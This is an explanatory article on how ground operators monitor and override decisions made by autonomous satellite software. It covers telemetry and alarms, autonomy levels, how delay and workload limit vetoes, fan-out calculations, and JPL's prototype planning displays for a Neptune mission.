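# Human oversight interfaces for AI-controlled satellites

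## How satellites are run from the ground and what they decide themselves

A human oversight interface for a satellite is the set of displays, alarms and command tools that operators, the people on the ground who monitor the satellite and can send it commands, use to follow what its software has decided and, where time allows, change it. For most of the history of spaceflight, satellites mainly carried out lists of instructions that operators had written, so checking on a satellite largely meant checking that it had followed the list. That check is not enough for satellites with onboard autonomy, which is software that chooses actions without waiting for a ground command. Satellites now cancel photographs because of cloud, shut down instruments after a fault and, in a few experiments, turn under the control of a neural network. To review such a choice, an operator has to find out what happened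 and why, often after the fact.

### One decision, from the satellite to the operator and back

The Carruthers Geocoronal Observatory is a NASA spacecraft that observes the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere from an orbit around a point between Earth and the Sun. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes its operations in enough detail to trace a single decision through them. Suppose a battery overheats while no ground station is in contact.

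If the temperature rises above a critical limit, the onboard computer automatically turns the spacecraft to face the Sun and rolls it slowly. If that is not enough, the computer switches to safe mode and powers down the scientific instruments, still without human involvement. It keeps the measurements in solid-state storage until the next pass, the period in which a ground station can exchange signals with a satellite. The Carruthers spacecraft has several passes a week through NASA's Deep Space Network of large antennas, with about twelve hours of downlink in all, and its operators receive nothing for the rest of the week.

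When a pass begins, the spacecraft sends down telemetry (measurements and messages about its own state). Computers at the control centre in Berkeley check the values against limits, and an automatic system notifies the operator on call if one is out of bounds. Flight controllers then use their judgement to respond. They are trained as first responders, either to put the observatory into a safe configuration before anyone investigates or to bring up the communications system so that the stored record of the anomaly can be sent down.

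In routine work, a science team in Illinois writes a plan as blocks of activity (where to point, which filter to use, how long to expose). A team at Berkeley converts the blocks into a command sequence, checks it against the spacecraft's constraints and uploads it with a time tag on every command. The spacecraft stores the sequence and executes each command at its tagged time. Operators send commands for immediate execution mainly in contingencies like the hot battery, or to see the effect of a changed instrument setting right away.

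In this example, the satellite decided to shut down its instruments before any operator knew there was a decision to make. An override is any human act that stops, reverses or replaces an automated decision, so switching the instruments back on would still count as one, but it would not recover the observations missed in the meantime.

The pace of the cycle varies a good deal between missions. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), notes that operators can steer some Earth orbiters almost as if by joystick, while other orbiters run "lights out", with little human monitoring unless something goes wrong. A Mars lander with a fault typically stops and waits for help, but a probe flying past a moon cannot stop. Passes can also be very short. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues report in *LeLaR* (2025) that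 passes last about twelve minutes at most for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities developed.

### What reaches the operator's screen

JPL missions use three general types of spacecraft data, according to Castano and colleagues. A channel is a series of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a temperature or the amount of memory in use. Channels date back to the earliest missions and remain the most widely used type, but engineers came to find pure time series a hindrance and added the other types. An event record marks a single event on board, with a text message detailing the spacecraft's state at that moment. An engineering data product is a larger bundle, such as a snapshot of part of the computer's memory. For the hot battery, a channel would show the temperature climbing, an event record would mark when the spacecraft began to protect itself, and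 a data product might hold enough of the computer's state to reconstruct the rest of what happened.

The satellite sends all three in packets, which ground software unpacks. Some operators watch displays that update as the data arrive, while others read reports and dashboards after processing is complete.

Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) point out in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that a satellite may have up to thousands of channels. People can't watch them all, so alarms first sort the readings. The usual kind is a limit alarm, which sounds when a measurement goes outside the lower and upper limits that engineers have set. Ground software at JPL also checks for forbidden combinations, such as two activities that must never overlap. Limit alarms are old and simple, but many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on them, according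 to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026).

Anyone can see why a limit alarm went off, but these alarms miss whatever goes wrong inside the limits. A dead sensor that keeps repeating a plausible temperature doesn't trigger one, and neither does a slow drift that hasn't yet reached the limit. Engineers usually find the subtler anomalies by hand, which Kotowski and colleagues call very expensive and error-prone.

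Alarms that look for unusual behaviour can also flag expected events. Kotowski and colleagues worked with spacecraft engineers to annotate years of real telemetry. In one mission, 31 of the 644 annotated events were anomalies and the other 613 were "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected changes such as a commanded manoeuvre or a calibration. An uncommanded reset is an anomaly, but in a telemetry channel it may look much the same as a commanded one, which is nominal. An operator can tell them apart by checking the list of commands sent. This check is less reliable when a satellite has onboard autonomy, because the software may order a reset that no one on the ground commanded. The operator then needs an event record of the onboard decision.

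### What the satellite decides, and by what method

Five kinds of automated decision matter most for oversight. One example of each:

- Fault response: Carruthers turns towards the Sun when a measurement passes a critical limit.
- Collision avoidance: a satellite's software works out that a piece of debris will pass too close and fires a thruster to change the orbit.
- Observation planning: CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite, looks ahead along its track and cancels a picture if cloud covers the scene, as described in JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025).
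- Image classification: a system on the satellite YAM-9 uses Gemma 3, a small Google DeepMind model that takes in both text and pictures, to label what an image shows, according to 24 Канал's *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу*.
- Attitude control: software on InnoCube sets the torque of three spinning wheels once a second to turn the satellite to the direction it should face.

Not every satellite makes all five of these decisions itself. The Carruthers navigation team, for example, has time to handle collision risk from the ground. But Buchner (2025) notes in *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* that satellites working close to one another may need to act within seconds to avoid a collision.

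The method behind a decision matters to the operator at least as much as its subject, because fixed rules, search-based planners and learned models each leave something different to explain. InnoCube is a convenient place to compare the first and the last, since it has flown both for the same job. Its standard controller computes the torque from a fixed formula:

τ = −k_p · sign(δq_s) · δq_v − k_d · (1 + δq_vᵀδq_v) · ω

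Here δq_s and δq_v are the two parts of a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes how far the satellite points away from its target, and ω is its rate of rotation. The first term pushes the satellite back towards the target, harder when the error is larger, and its sign makes the satellite turn the shorter way round. The second term brakes the rotation. The gains k_p and k_d are constants that engineers tuned by hand. An operator who has the error and the rotation rate in telemetry can recompute the torque and identify which term produced it. Fault rules are simpler still, because the measurement, the limit and the time when the measurement crossed the limit explain the whole response.

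InnoCube's learned attitude controller calculates three torques from 39 numbers, including the pointing error now and one second earlier, the wheel speeds, the local magnetic field and the last torques applied. Djebko and colleagues trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that score well. An operator with the inputs and a copy of the network could reproduce its output exactly. That would confirm that the computer had worked properly, but it would not give a reason for the torque that a person could check, because no single weight in the network stands for braking or for pushing back. InnoCube's designers therefore added a fixed rule, the "Safety Cage", which compares telemetry with preset limits and switches the network off if the satellite behaves abnormally. An operator can easily explain the shutdown,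 even if the behaviour that led to it remains unexplained. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has also flown a neural network for attitude control, as reported in Mediasat's *Військові США передали керування супутником штучному інтелекту просто на орбіті* (2026).

Observation-planning software has more possible targets than time or energy, so it looks for the choice that scores best. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) describes many existing methods as greedy, meaning they take whichever location offers the highest immediate reward within the constraints. This approach is nearly a fixed rule and about as easy to explain. A planner that searches further ahead may pass over a good target now to keep energy for a better one later. It makes that decision by comparing whole plans, and an operator can follow the comparison only with a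 record of the rejected plan, its score and the constraint that ruled it out. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) mentions that researchers have also proposed learned planners for the same task. An operator who knows only that a satellite plans its own observations therefore can't tell what sort of explanation to expect.

Many systems mix the methods. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, set out the onboard sequence in five steps:

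1. Take an image of the ground ahead and move it to the processor.
2. Analyse the image.
3. Turn the analysis into a target and into pointing commands.
4. Swing the satellite round.
5. Photograph the ground below, analyse that picture and send the analysis down.

According to JPL, the satellite in the July 2025 test took less than 90 seconds to look ahead and choose where to point, with no human involved. A trained algorithm found the clouds, and planning software chose the direction. If the satellite wrongly cancels a picture, the algorithm may have mistaken bright ground for cloud, or the planning software may have made poor use of a correct cloud map. Operators could not tell which from a log of the final pointing angle. The lookahead image would help, but it may be too large for the satellite to send.

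### The operator as supervisor

In this division of labour, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer does the continuous work. An airline pilot does this when setting a destination and altitude and then watching the autopilot. Signal delay was an early reason for using supervisory control in space, because a system becomes unstable when a person tries to steer it continuously through a delay. Buchner, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, says the supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes, and learns for next time. Monitoring takes up most of the supervisor's hours.

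Good monitoring depends on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them, and projecting what happens next. In the Carruthers example, an operator at level 1 sees that the spacecraft faces the Sun and that its instruments are off. At level 2, the operator understands that the battery overheated and the spacecraft protected itself. At level 3, the operator judges whether the battery will last until the next pass. A screen packed with channel values mostly helps with level 1. Buchner describes current control rooms much like this, with dense telemetry, flat plots of values over time and, often, separate displays and alarms for separate subsystems.

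The supervisor also has to decide how far to trust the software, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little leaves a useful system idle. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as far as its reliability in the case at hand warrants, and that reliability is difficult to judge. The model behind the YAM-9 system classified 88.2% of 7,960 satellite images correctly in ground tests, according to 24 Канал, and had since run only two sessions in orbit. An operator looking at one label needs to know whether the system tends to fail on that sort of image, which an average doesn't show.

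Researchers who study alarms distinguish two behaviours that are both commonly called trust: compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which in its narrower sense is leaving the system alone because there has been no alert. According to the work that Buchner reviews, a false alarm weakens both, while a missed fault weakens only reliance. An alarm that goes off at every commanded calibration therefore leads operators to ignore alerts and makes them less confident that no alert means no fault. An operator's inaction does not prove trust, since heavy workload or poor training can also cause it.

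### How much the human still does

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) presents a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the car industry's levels of self-driving.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, basic controllability | Enters safe mode after an anomaly; otherwise follows commands | Analyses every situation, chooses every action, schedules all contact |
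| 1, ground systems assistance | Reports its own assessment of its situation | Checks that assessment against other telemetry; still commands everything |
| 2, advanced assistance | Identifies faults, forecasts risks and drafts remedies | Evaluates, changes and approves the remedies, and starts any action |
| 3, partial automation | Acts on faults and risks without approval; proposes plans for the mission | Monitors the fault responses; approves or refuses the mission plans |
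| 4, full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Reviews decisions on a regular schedule; helps to set the mission's parameters |
| 5, autonomous | Sets its own mission parameters and plans; reports on request | Looks in occasionally |

The important change for interface design is from approving the satellite's actions to reviewing them, which happens at level 3 for faults and level 4 for mission plans. Below those levels, the satellite doesn't act until a person agrees, so the display has to help that person choose among options. From those levels up, the display shows what the satellite is already doing or has done, and the person has to notice problems without being prompted.

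The scale is rough. Baker and Phillips wrote it for discussions with lawmakers, officials and the public, and they concede that its terms are loose and that it gives designers little help. One satellite can also operate at different levels for different functions. CogniSAT-6 chose its own pictures in a July 2025 test, which looks like level 4 for that function, but people had set up the experiment.

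Approval from the ground may not come from a person. Baker and Phillips propose a parallel scale for ground systems, and at level 3 of that scale ground software acts on faults without human approval. A satellite at level 2 of the spacecraft scale could then send its proposed remedy down and receive permission from another program, without any person seeing the decision. The satellite would still be rated level 2.

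### What an operator's view has to answer

Castano and colleagues organise their work around the goals operators send to the spacecraft, why the software handled them as it did, and the spacecraft's resulting state. For an operator who may want to override a decision, these topics amount to five questions.

What did the satellite do? Event records can answer this, provided that they list onboard decisions alongside commands from the ground.

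How to explain a satellite's decision depends on whether a rule, a planner or a neural network made it. The explanation also requires the goals that the operators sent up, because without them nobody can tell whether a skipped target was a mistake.

If a satellite only follows commands, operators can work out much of its state from those commands. This is harder with an autonomous satellite, which may have used energy or memory in response to something operators have not yet seen.

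Operators of conventional missions usually prepare one prediction for each part of the spacecraft's state and compare telemetry with it. With an onboard planner, many different courses of action can be consistent with the operators' goals. Operators therefore need simulations of a range of courses the satellite might take, and a departure from the most likely one does not by itself indicate a problem.

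The review window is the time between an operator's first sight of a decision and the last moment at which a command can still change it. An operator can change a picture scheduled for tomorrow until the last pass before it is taken. InnoCube replaces each wheel torque with the next one after a second. In CogniSAT-6's test, there was in practice no review window for the pictures the satellite took or cancelled.

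## How delay and workload limit an operator's power to override

An operator can override a satellite's decision only after reviewing it, and only if the command then reaches the satellite in time. A heavy workload can prevent the review, and delay can make the command arrive too late. The calculations below roughly estimate these effects. Many of the inputs are illustrative round numbers, invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow rather than measured on a mission.

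### Five forms of override

Suppose that a satellite's software has scheduled a thruster burn to avoid a piece of debris. Operators who disagree with it have five forms of override:

1. Veto: cancel the burn before it starts.
2. Abort: stop the thruster partway through.
3. Reversal: command a second burn afterwards to bring the satellite back to its old orbit.
4. Change of goals or limits: leave this burn alone but alter the rule for later ones, for example by raising the collision probability at which the software acts.
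5. Switching off: take avoidance burns away from the software until operators turn the function back on.

An abort is the hardest override to get through because operators must be in contact with the satellite during the burn. It can also leave the satellite in an unplanned orbit. A veto requires contact at some point before the burn. Operators can send a reversal on any later pass, but it uses more fuel, and no command can recover a missed picture or undo a collision.

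Operators can change the software's goals or limits even under very long delays, because the change only has to arrive before the next decision it should govern. A command to switch the automation off is just as easy to send, but someone then has to do the work the software was doing. If engineers let the satellite plan its own avoidance burns because the ground was too slow, switching that function off leaves the satellite unprotected between passes.

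*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966) describes an experiment in which people moved a block across a screen with a pair of simulated fingers. They could steer the fingers directly or hand control to one of three automatic routines, such as one that gripped the block and lifted it. The computer ignored the person's steering while a routine ran, so anyone who wanted to override the routine had to switch it off first.

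Designers also have to decide whether the satellite should wait for approval or act unless vetoed, since no command will arrive if a pass fails. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call acting unless vetoed management by exception. In their simulated drone missions, the computer announced that it was about to arm or fire a weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto it. For an avoidance burn, acting by default is probably safer, since a failed pass would otherwise leave the satellite on its collision course. Waiting makes more sense for a step that is irreversible and not urgent, such as bringing an old satellite down to burn up.

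### When a veto can still arrive

For a veto to work, five intervals have to fit between the satellite's decision and the point of no return, after which no command can change the outcome:

wait for downlink + signal travel down + human review + wait for uplink + signal travel up < time to the point of no return

Human review here means everything people do on the ground, from noticing the decision to preparing the command. It must be finished within the review window, which closes at the last moment a command can be sent and still arrive in time.

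An illustrative satellite in low orbit circles the Earth every 96 minutes and has one 10-minute pass over a ground station per orbit. Its signals take thousandths of a second to reach the ground, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for a pass. If the satellite decides on a burn just after a pass ends, at minute 0, its next passes run from minutes 86 to 96 and 182 to 192.

If the burn is due at minute 60, nobody can veto it, because operators first learn of it at minute 86, 26 minutes after it was due. If the burn is due at minute 240, they see the decision at minute 86 and can send a veto as late as minute 192. That gives them 106 minutes to review the decision, although for 86 of those minutes they can't send the satellite anything, including requests for more data.

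The window for overriding a burn grows in steps. Operators have the same ten minutes for any burn between minute 96 and minute 182, because the only useful pass ends at minute 96. An extra hour of notice within that range adds no time. If the burn is ten minutes later, just after minute 192, they have 106 minutes. The display should count down to the end of the last useful pass, because a countdown to the burn would mislead operators about how long they have to override it.

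A decision made just after a pass is the worst case. If the satellite is instead equally likely to decide at any point in the 96-minute cycle and always burns 60 minutes later, about 73% of its decisions reach the ground with some time left for a veto. A five-minute review reduces that share to about 63%.

More ground stations shorten the wait for a pass. A relay satellite that keeps both the satellite and a ground station in view removes nearly all of that wait. A relay in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds only about a quarter of a second of delay each way. The table shows the effect of these changes on the same two burns.

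| Contact with the satellite (illustrative) | Review window, burn at minute 60 | Review window, burn at minute 240 |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-minute pass per orbit | None | Minute 86 to minute 192 |
| Four evenly spaced 10-minute passes per orbit | Minute 14 to minute 48 | Minute 14 to minute 240 |
| Continuous contact through relays | Almost the full 60 minutes | Almost the full 240 minutes |

Real windows are often shorter than these. The Earth turns beneath the orbit, so a low satellite may come within range of a single station on only some of its orbits. Passes also fail, and if the one at minute 86 does, the window for the burn at minute 240 shrinks from 106 minutes to 10. The point of no return may come before the burn, for instance if the satellite has to start turning beforehand. Operators may also have to check a new command against the spacecraft's constraints before sending it, as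 the Carruthers team does with its routine sequences. Accident and incident reports describe cases in which time ran out.

At Neptune, more antennas would hardly help. A radio signal takes about four hours each way, so even with unbroken contact, a veto arrives at least eight hours after the spacecraft's decision, plus any time spent on review. Operators therefore can't stop an action that the spacecraft takes less than eight hours after deciding on it. If it decides ten hours ahead, they see the decision at hour 4 and have to send a veto by hour 6, which leaves two hours for review.

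Castano and colleagues set their study on an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, partly because of this delay. In one scenario, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume and rearranges the plan to observe it as well. In another, a camera reset uses up time, and the software skips lower-priority targets to save the observations that the mission can make only once. Close flybys are short, so a veto would probably arrive after the spacecraft had left. Operators therefore override the software mostly by changing its goals, which they have to rank before the flyby. Scientists can plan more observations than the spacecraft has resources for, because the ranking determines which ones it is likely to drop. After the flyby, the team works out what the software did and adjusts the goals for the next one.

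### What early experiments found about delay

Engineers began to study how people cope with signal delay when they were planning vehicles for the Moon, which a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, found little useful published data and started with the geometry of the problem. A driver on Earth who steers a lunar vehicle by television sees where the vehicle was 1.3 seconds ago, and each command takes another 1.3 seconds to reach it.

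The driver therefore has to compensate for a gap of 2θ. Adams thought people could do this to some degree by remembering their latest commands, whose effects had not yet appeared on the screen, and adding those effects to the picture. To measure how control gets worse with delay, Adams had two engineering students follow a moving line on an oscilloscope. A loop of tape between the recording and playback heads of a tape recorder produced delays of a quarter of a second to six seconds. Adams warned readers not to treat the results as data about a lunar vehicle.

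An operator deciding whether to veto a command faces the same gap. An operator watching a spacecraft at Neptune sees its state from four hours ago and has to judge what a command will do four hours from now. This requires projection, level 3 of situation awareness, across eight hours. Adams's method also requires the driver to know every command the vehicle has received, which is no longer possible once the spacecraft plans for itself.

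Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between a person's controls and a remote arm. Without instruction, most operators adopted the same method of making a movement, stopping, and waiting to see the result before making the next one. It worked well enough that Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take with a delay using data from trials without one. But this "move-and-wait" strategy requires objects to stay still during the wait, as a block on a table would, so it doesn't work for two objects on a collision course in orbit.

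McCandlish's simulation added a condition closer to a satellite pass, in which people saw the scene only intermittently, and their performance did not seem to suffer. McCandlish suggested that several operators might therefore share one video channel. The evidence for this is thin, because the subjects were three friends who practised for several hundred hours in total, and a block at rest does not move between views. McCandlish also found some advantage in calling up automatic routines when a task was hard to control by hand.

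Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, took up the problem of delay for work on the Moon and beyond. Sheridan later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the lunar lander Surveyor showed this problem vividly on an actual mission, and that supervisory control soon offered a way around it. Supervisory control also helped when there was no delay but a machine had to react faster than a distant person could, for example to avoid a collision. For satellites in low orbit, the need for fast reactions may matter more than delay, because a relay can remove most of the delay but does not make the operator any quicker.

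Sheridan also describes two ways to use a computer model of the remote machine. In the first, each command goes to the machine and the model at once, and the operator sees the model's prediction drawn over the delayed picture. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993), a review of thirty years of research, covers demonstrations of such predictive displays. In the second, the operator tries a command on the model alone and sends it only if the result looks good. The second suits a veto better because an operator could compare the predicted results of allowing and blocking a burn. However, running the model uses up part of the review window.

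### How many satellites one person can supervise

A satellite also has to operate on its own when its operator is busy with another. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich point out that a communication delay affects a machine much as neglect does, so designs that help it cope with one help with the other.

Suppose a company runs 500 satellites, each makes two decisions a day that deserve a review, and each review takes three minutes. These figures are illustrative, and the real volume of collision-avoidance decisions can only come from operating records. The reviews would take 500 × 2 × 3 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 operator-hours, a day. On average, slightly more than two people would have to be reviewing decisions around the clock.

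The company would need more than two people on duty. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three people on duty around the clock would each be busy about 69% of the time. This would take nine eight-hour shifts a day, with no allowance for any other work.

Robotics researchers express the same calculation as fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich start from the share of an operator's time that one machine takes up, which is IT / (IT + NT). Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the machine. Neglect time (NT) is how long the machine can then run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

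fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Driving an ordinary car leaves almost no neglect time, so the fan-out is close to one. A satellite in the illustrative fleet needs three minutes of attention in every 720, which gives a fan-out of 717 / 3 + 1 = 240. Dividing 500 satellites by 240 gives the same answer as before, a little over two people.

This holds only under generous assumptions. The satellites must be alike and independent, no two can need attention at once, and the operator must notice every decision immediately. The three minutes also must not increase with the number of satellites. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, doubt the last assumption. They divide interaction time into choosing which machine needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer as machines are added, and recalling takes longer as their situations become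 more varied. An operator may remember what each of ten satellites was doing, but could hardly do so for 240.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having eight people race for cash prizes. Each person steered up to 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. The robots came in three types with identical controls. People kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, 2.9 of a type that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 of a type that planned its own short routes. Olsen and Wood used these averages and the time each robot stayed active to calculate the effort per interaction. It was about the same for all three types, as the formula predicts when the controls don't change.

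They then ran the race on a lower-resolution display, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. The calculated effort rose by about a quarter for the two more capable types of robot and by 46% for the simplest. Fan-out for the best robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0, which means a person could run about a fifth fewer of them, even though the robots had not changed. The formula also fitted less well in this race because the effort was no longer the same for every type.

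More autonomy doesn't always reduce the operator's workload. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions as statements in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than the operator saves. The same could happen with a satellite that makes fewer but more complicated decisions. If each satellite in the illustrative fleet made one decision a day instead of two, and each decision took nine minutes to review instead of three, the daily workload would rise from 50 hours to 75.

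Cummings and Mitchell found a larger problem, which was that operators failed to notice that a machine needed them. They asked 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, to supervise four simulated drones. Problems that operators hadn't noticed waited 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for problems that were queuing behind another task. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

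fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Including waiting time lowered the estimates of how many drones one person could control by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, the one with the 30-second veto, in which operators still had to change routes and plans themselves. More help was not always better. When one version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. If the same reductions applied to the satellite fleet, which nobody has shown, a fan-out of 240 would drop to between about 80 and 150.

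Part of the gap between calculated and actual fan-out may come from trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. An operator who checks a satellite every hour when it needs checking only twice a day uses attention that other satellites may need, so calibrated trust affects staffing as well as safety.

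*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to reach a contrary result, that the largest workable team is never smaller than fan-out and sometimes larger. Variation in how long robots can run alone and how long people spend with them matters, as does the order in which people attend to them. In a simulated survey task, the robots covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than when the operator served them in order of arrival. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a team can still gain from a surveying robot that loses some coverage while it waits in a queue, whereas a scheduled burn goes ahead whether or not anyone has reached it.

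Reviews can fall behind even when operators have enough capacity on average. The illustrative fleet produces about 42 decisions an hour, and three operators can review 60. If decisions arrive at three times the normal rate for one hour, 65 will be left over, and the last will wait more than an hour. A smaller backlog can form during a single pass. In a ten-minute pass, one operator can finish three reviews of three minutes each. If a satellite sends down five decisions that will all take effect before the next pass, two will go unreviewed. The queue should therefore start with the decisions whose review windows close soonest, regardless of when they arrived.

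### Reviewing everything, a sample or the exceptions

Most operators of a large fleet would want to cut the 50 hours, and the obvious way is to have ground software flag the decisions that look wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 of the fleet's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, and that the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It then flags 9 of the 10 wrong decisions and, on average, 49.5 of the 990 right ones, so only about 15% of its flags (9 of 58.5) are correct.

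Most of the checker's flags are false, however accurate it may sound, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Catching every wrong decision would raise the proportion of true flags only to 17%, while cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of right decisions would raise it to 48%. A designer who wants operators to take flags seriously should usually start by reducing false flags, though a stricter threshold will probably let more real errors through. Flags are also less likely to be true when the satellite makes fewer errors. If only 1 decision in 1,000 were wrong, fewer than 2% of the same checker's flags would be true.

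Buchner's review found that false alarms make operators less willing to act on alerts, and in this example about 85% of the flags are false. If operators started to dismiss half the flags without reading them, they would see only 4 or 5 of the 10 wrong decisions, although the checker had flagged 9.

The table compares four ways to divide the work, using the same illustrative fleet.

| What operators review | Decisions a day | Operator-hours a day | Wrong decisions seen, out of 10 |
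|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Flagged decisions only | About 59 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Flagged decisions and 50 random unflagged ones | About 109 | 5.4 | Slightly more than 9 |

Reviewing everything looks safest partly because the table is based on perfect reviewers. If a reviewer instead recognises 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly vetoes 2% of right ones, reviewing everything would stop 8 wrong decisions a day and cancel about 20 good ones. Reviewing only the flagged decisions would stop about 7 and cancel 1. Twenty needless cancellations may be tolerable if the decisions are about pictures, but cancelling one good avoidance burn could destroy a satellite. These numbers still overstate the benefits of full review, because they are based on reviewers being as alert on the 150th decision of a shift as on the first.

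Random sampling is a poor way to stop individual errors, because on about a third of days a random tenth of decisions would include none of the 10 wrong ones. It is more useful for measuring how often the software goes wrong, including in ways the checker doesn't detect. The checker may make the same mistakes as the satellite. If both identify clouds with the same algorithm, both will mistake the same bright ground for cloud, and the checker will never flag the error. Reviewing 50 unflagged decisions a day would catch the checker's one daily miss only about once in 19 days, so this sampling is slow and mostly helps operators change goals or limits rather than veto decisions.

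These calculations treat errors as independent, which is doubtful for a fleet that runs the same software. A faulty update could cause all 500 satellites to make the same mistake on the same afternoon. A small sample would reveal the mistake, but reviewing and vetoing the decisions one at a time would take 25 operator-hours, and many of the review windows would close before the work was done. Operators could respond faster by changing the faulty limit or switching the function off, with a single command to each satellite at its next pass.

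## Prototype displays that explain an onboard planner's choices

The length of a review depends largely on how quickly an operator can see what the software did and why. JPL researchers designed displays to show this for their imagined Neptune mission, in a project scheduled for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. For the main study, Castano and colleagues wrote eight scenarios, designed screens for planning a flyby and for reading the telemetry afterwards, and tested mock-ups with six people.

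Some of the scenarios involve decisions other than what to photograph. In one, the software monitors the magnetic field around Neptune and decides whether to store detailed readings or a smaller summary. In another, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, so the fault-protection software interrupts a photograph and the planner has to reschedule it for later. Since a veto would usually reach Neptune too late, operators would use the displays mainly to set goals for the next flyby.

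### Why one prediction is no longer enough

Operators of a conventional mission know the command sequence in advance, so it is useful for them to prepare a single prediction. An onboard planner, however, chooses its activities in response to events during the mission. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that a small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to a drastically different course of action that still follows the operators' intent.

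Suppose a spacecraft is expected to finish a flyby with its battery 75% charged if it only maps Triton, but 60% charged if it also finds a plume (a jet of material rising from the surface) and takes extra pictures. Operators who had prepared only the mapping prediction would mistake a 60% reading for a fault. Averaging the two predictions would be worse, because neither course should produce a charge of 67.5%.

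Operators can also make the opposite error and miss a real problem because a reading looks normal. If the battery is weak and the planner drops two observations to save energy, the charge may still finish at 75%, as predicted. Castano, Rossi and colleagues warn that onboard autonomy can hide a weak subsystem by planning around it. Operators therefore have to check both the reading and what the spacecraft did to reach it.

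The number of acceptable courses grows quickly with the number of possible events. Three independent events, such as a plume, a storm and a camera reset, allow eight combinations, and each event can happen at different times. JPL therefore prepared thousands of predicted outcomes, which are simulated courses the spacecraft might take, and compared telemetry with them. *Operations for Autonomy* (JPL, 2023) describes this as a change from checking whether behaviour is "nominal" to checking whether it is "in family", meaning similar to something the team has simulated.

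### Planning a flyby

Scientists, engineers and operators plan each flyby together with an autonomy engineer, a new role for someone who understands both ordinary operations and the onboard software. They begin by entering goals. In the Science Planning tool, a scientist searches the coming flybys for chances to make an observation, clicks a target on a 3D model of Triton and sees the area the camera would cover. The scientist can save the observation as a goal, or make it conditional on an event. For example, the spacecraft could monitor one location and take follow-up pictures only if its software detects a plume there.

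The team also ranks the goals. Castano and colleagues note that missions do not usually record such rankings, because they emerge from discussion. Unrecorded rankings work when the same people then write the schedule, but an onboard planner needs an exact rule for when to interrupt mapping to photograph a plume, and an operator who reviews the interruption later needs to see that rule. On a separate screen, the team sets measures of progress. If the mission needs ten plume observations, each could count as 10% of the campaign.

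Scientists and engineers next enter the uncertainties in the Variability Definition tool. Scientists estimate, for example, how many plumes the spacecraft is likely to find, and engineers enter the probability of a camera fault or a range for how long an activity will take. These estimates determine which situations the simulations will cover, and therefore what operators will later regard as normal.

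The software then turns the goals into a task network, a graph that connects tasks to their conditions and effects. Photographing a plume, for example, might require a working camera and a minimum battery charge, and would use some storage. The team sends this network to the spacecraft instead of a timed list of commands, so it is the best record of the planner's inputs. Operators can inspect the network as a graph or as a timeline. To produce the timeline, the tool runs a copy of the onboard planner on the most likely case. If a goal does not fit into the schedule, the tool displays a warning with the most likely reason. Operators can also step through the planning cycles to see how the schedule changed.

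One likely case is not enough to approve a plan, so a prediction engine repeats three steps:

1. Draw a value at random for each uncertain quantity.
2. Run the simulated spacecraft, with its planner, on those values.
3. Store the result.

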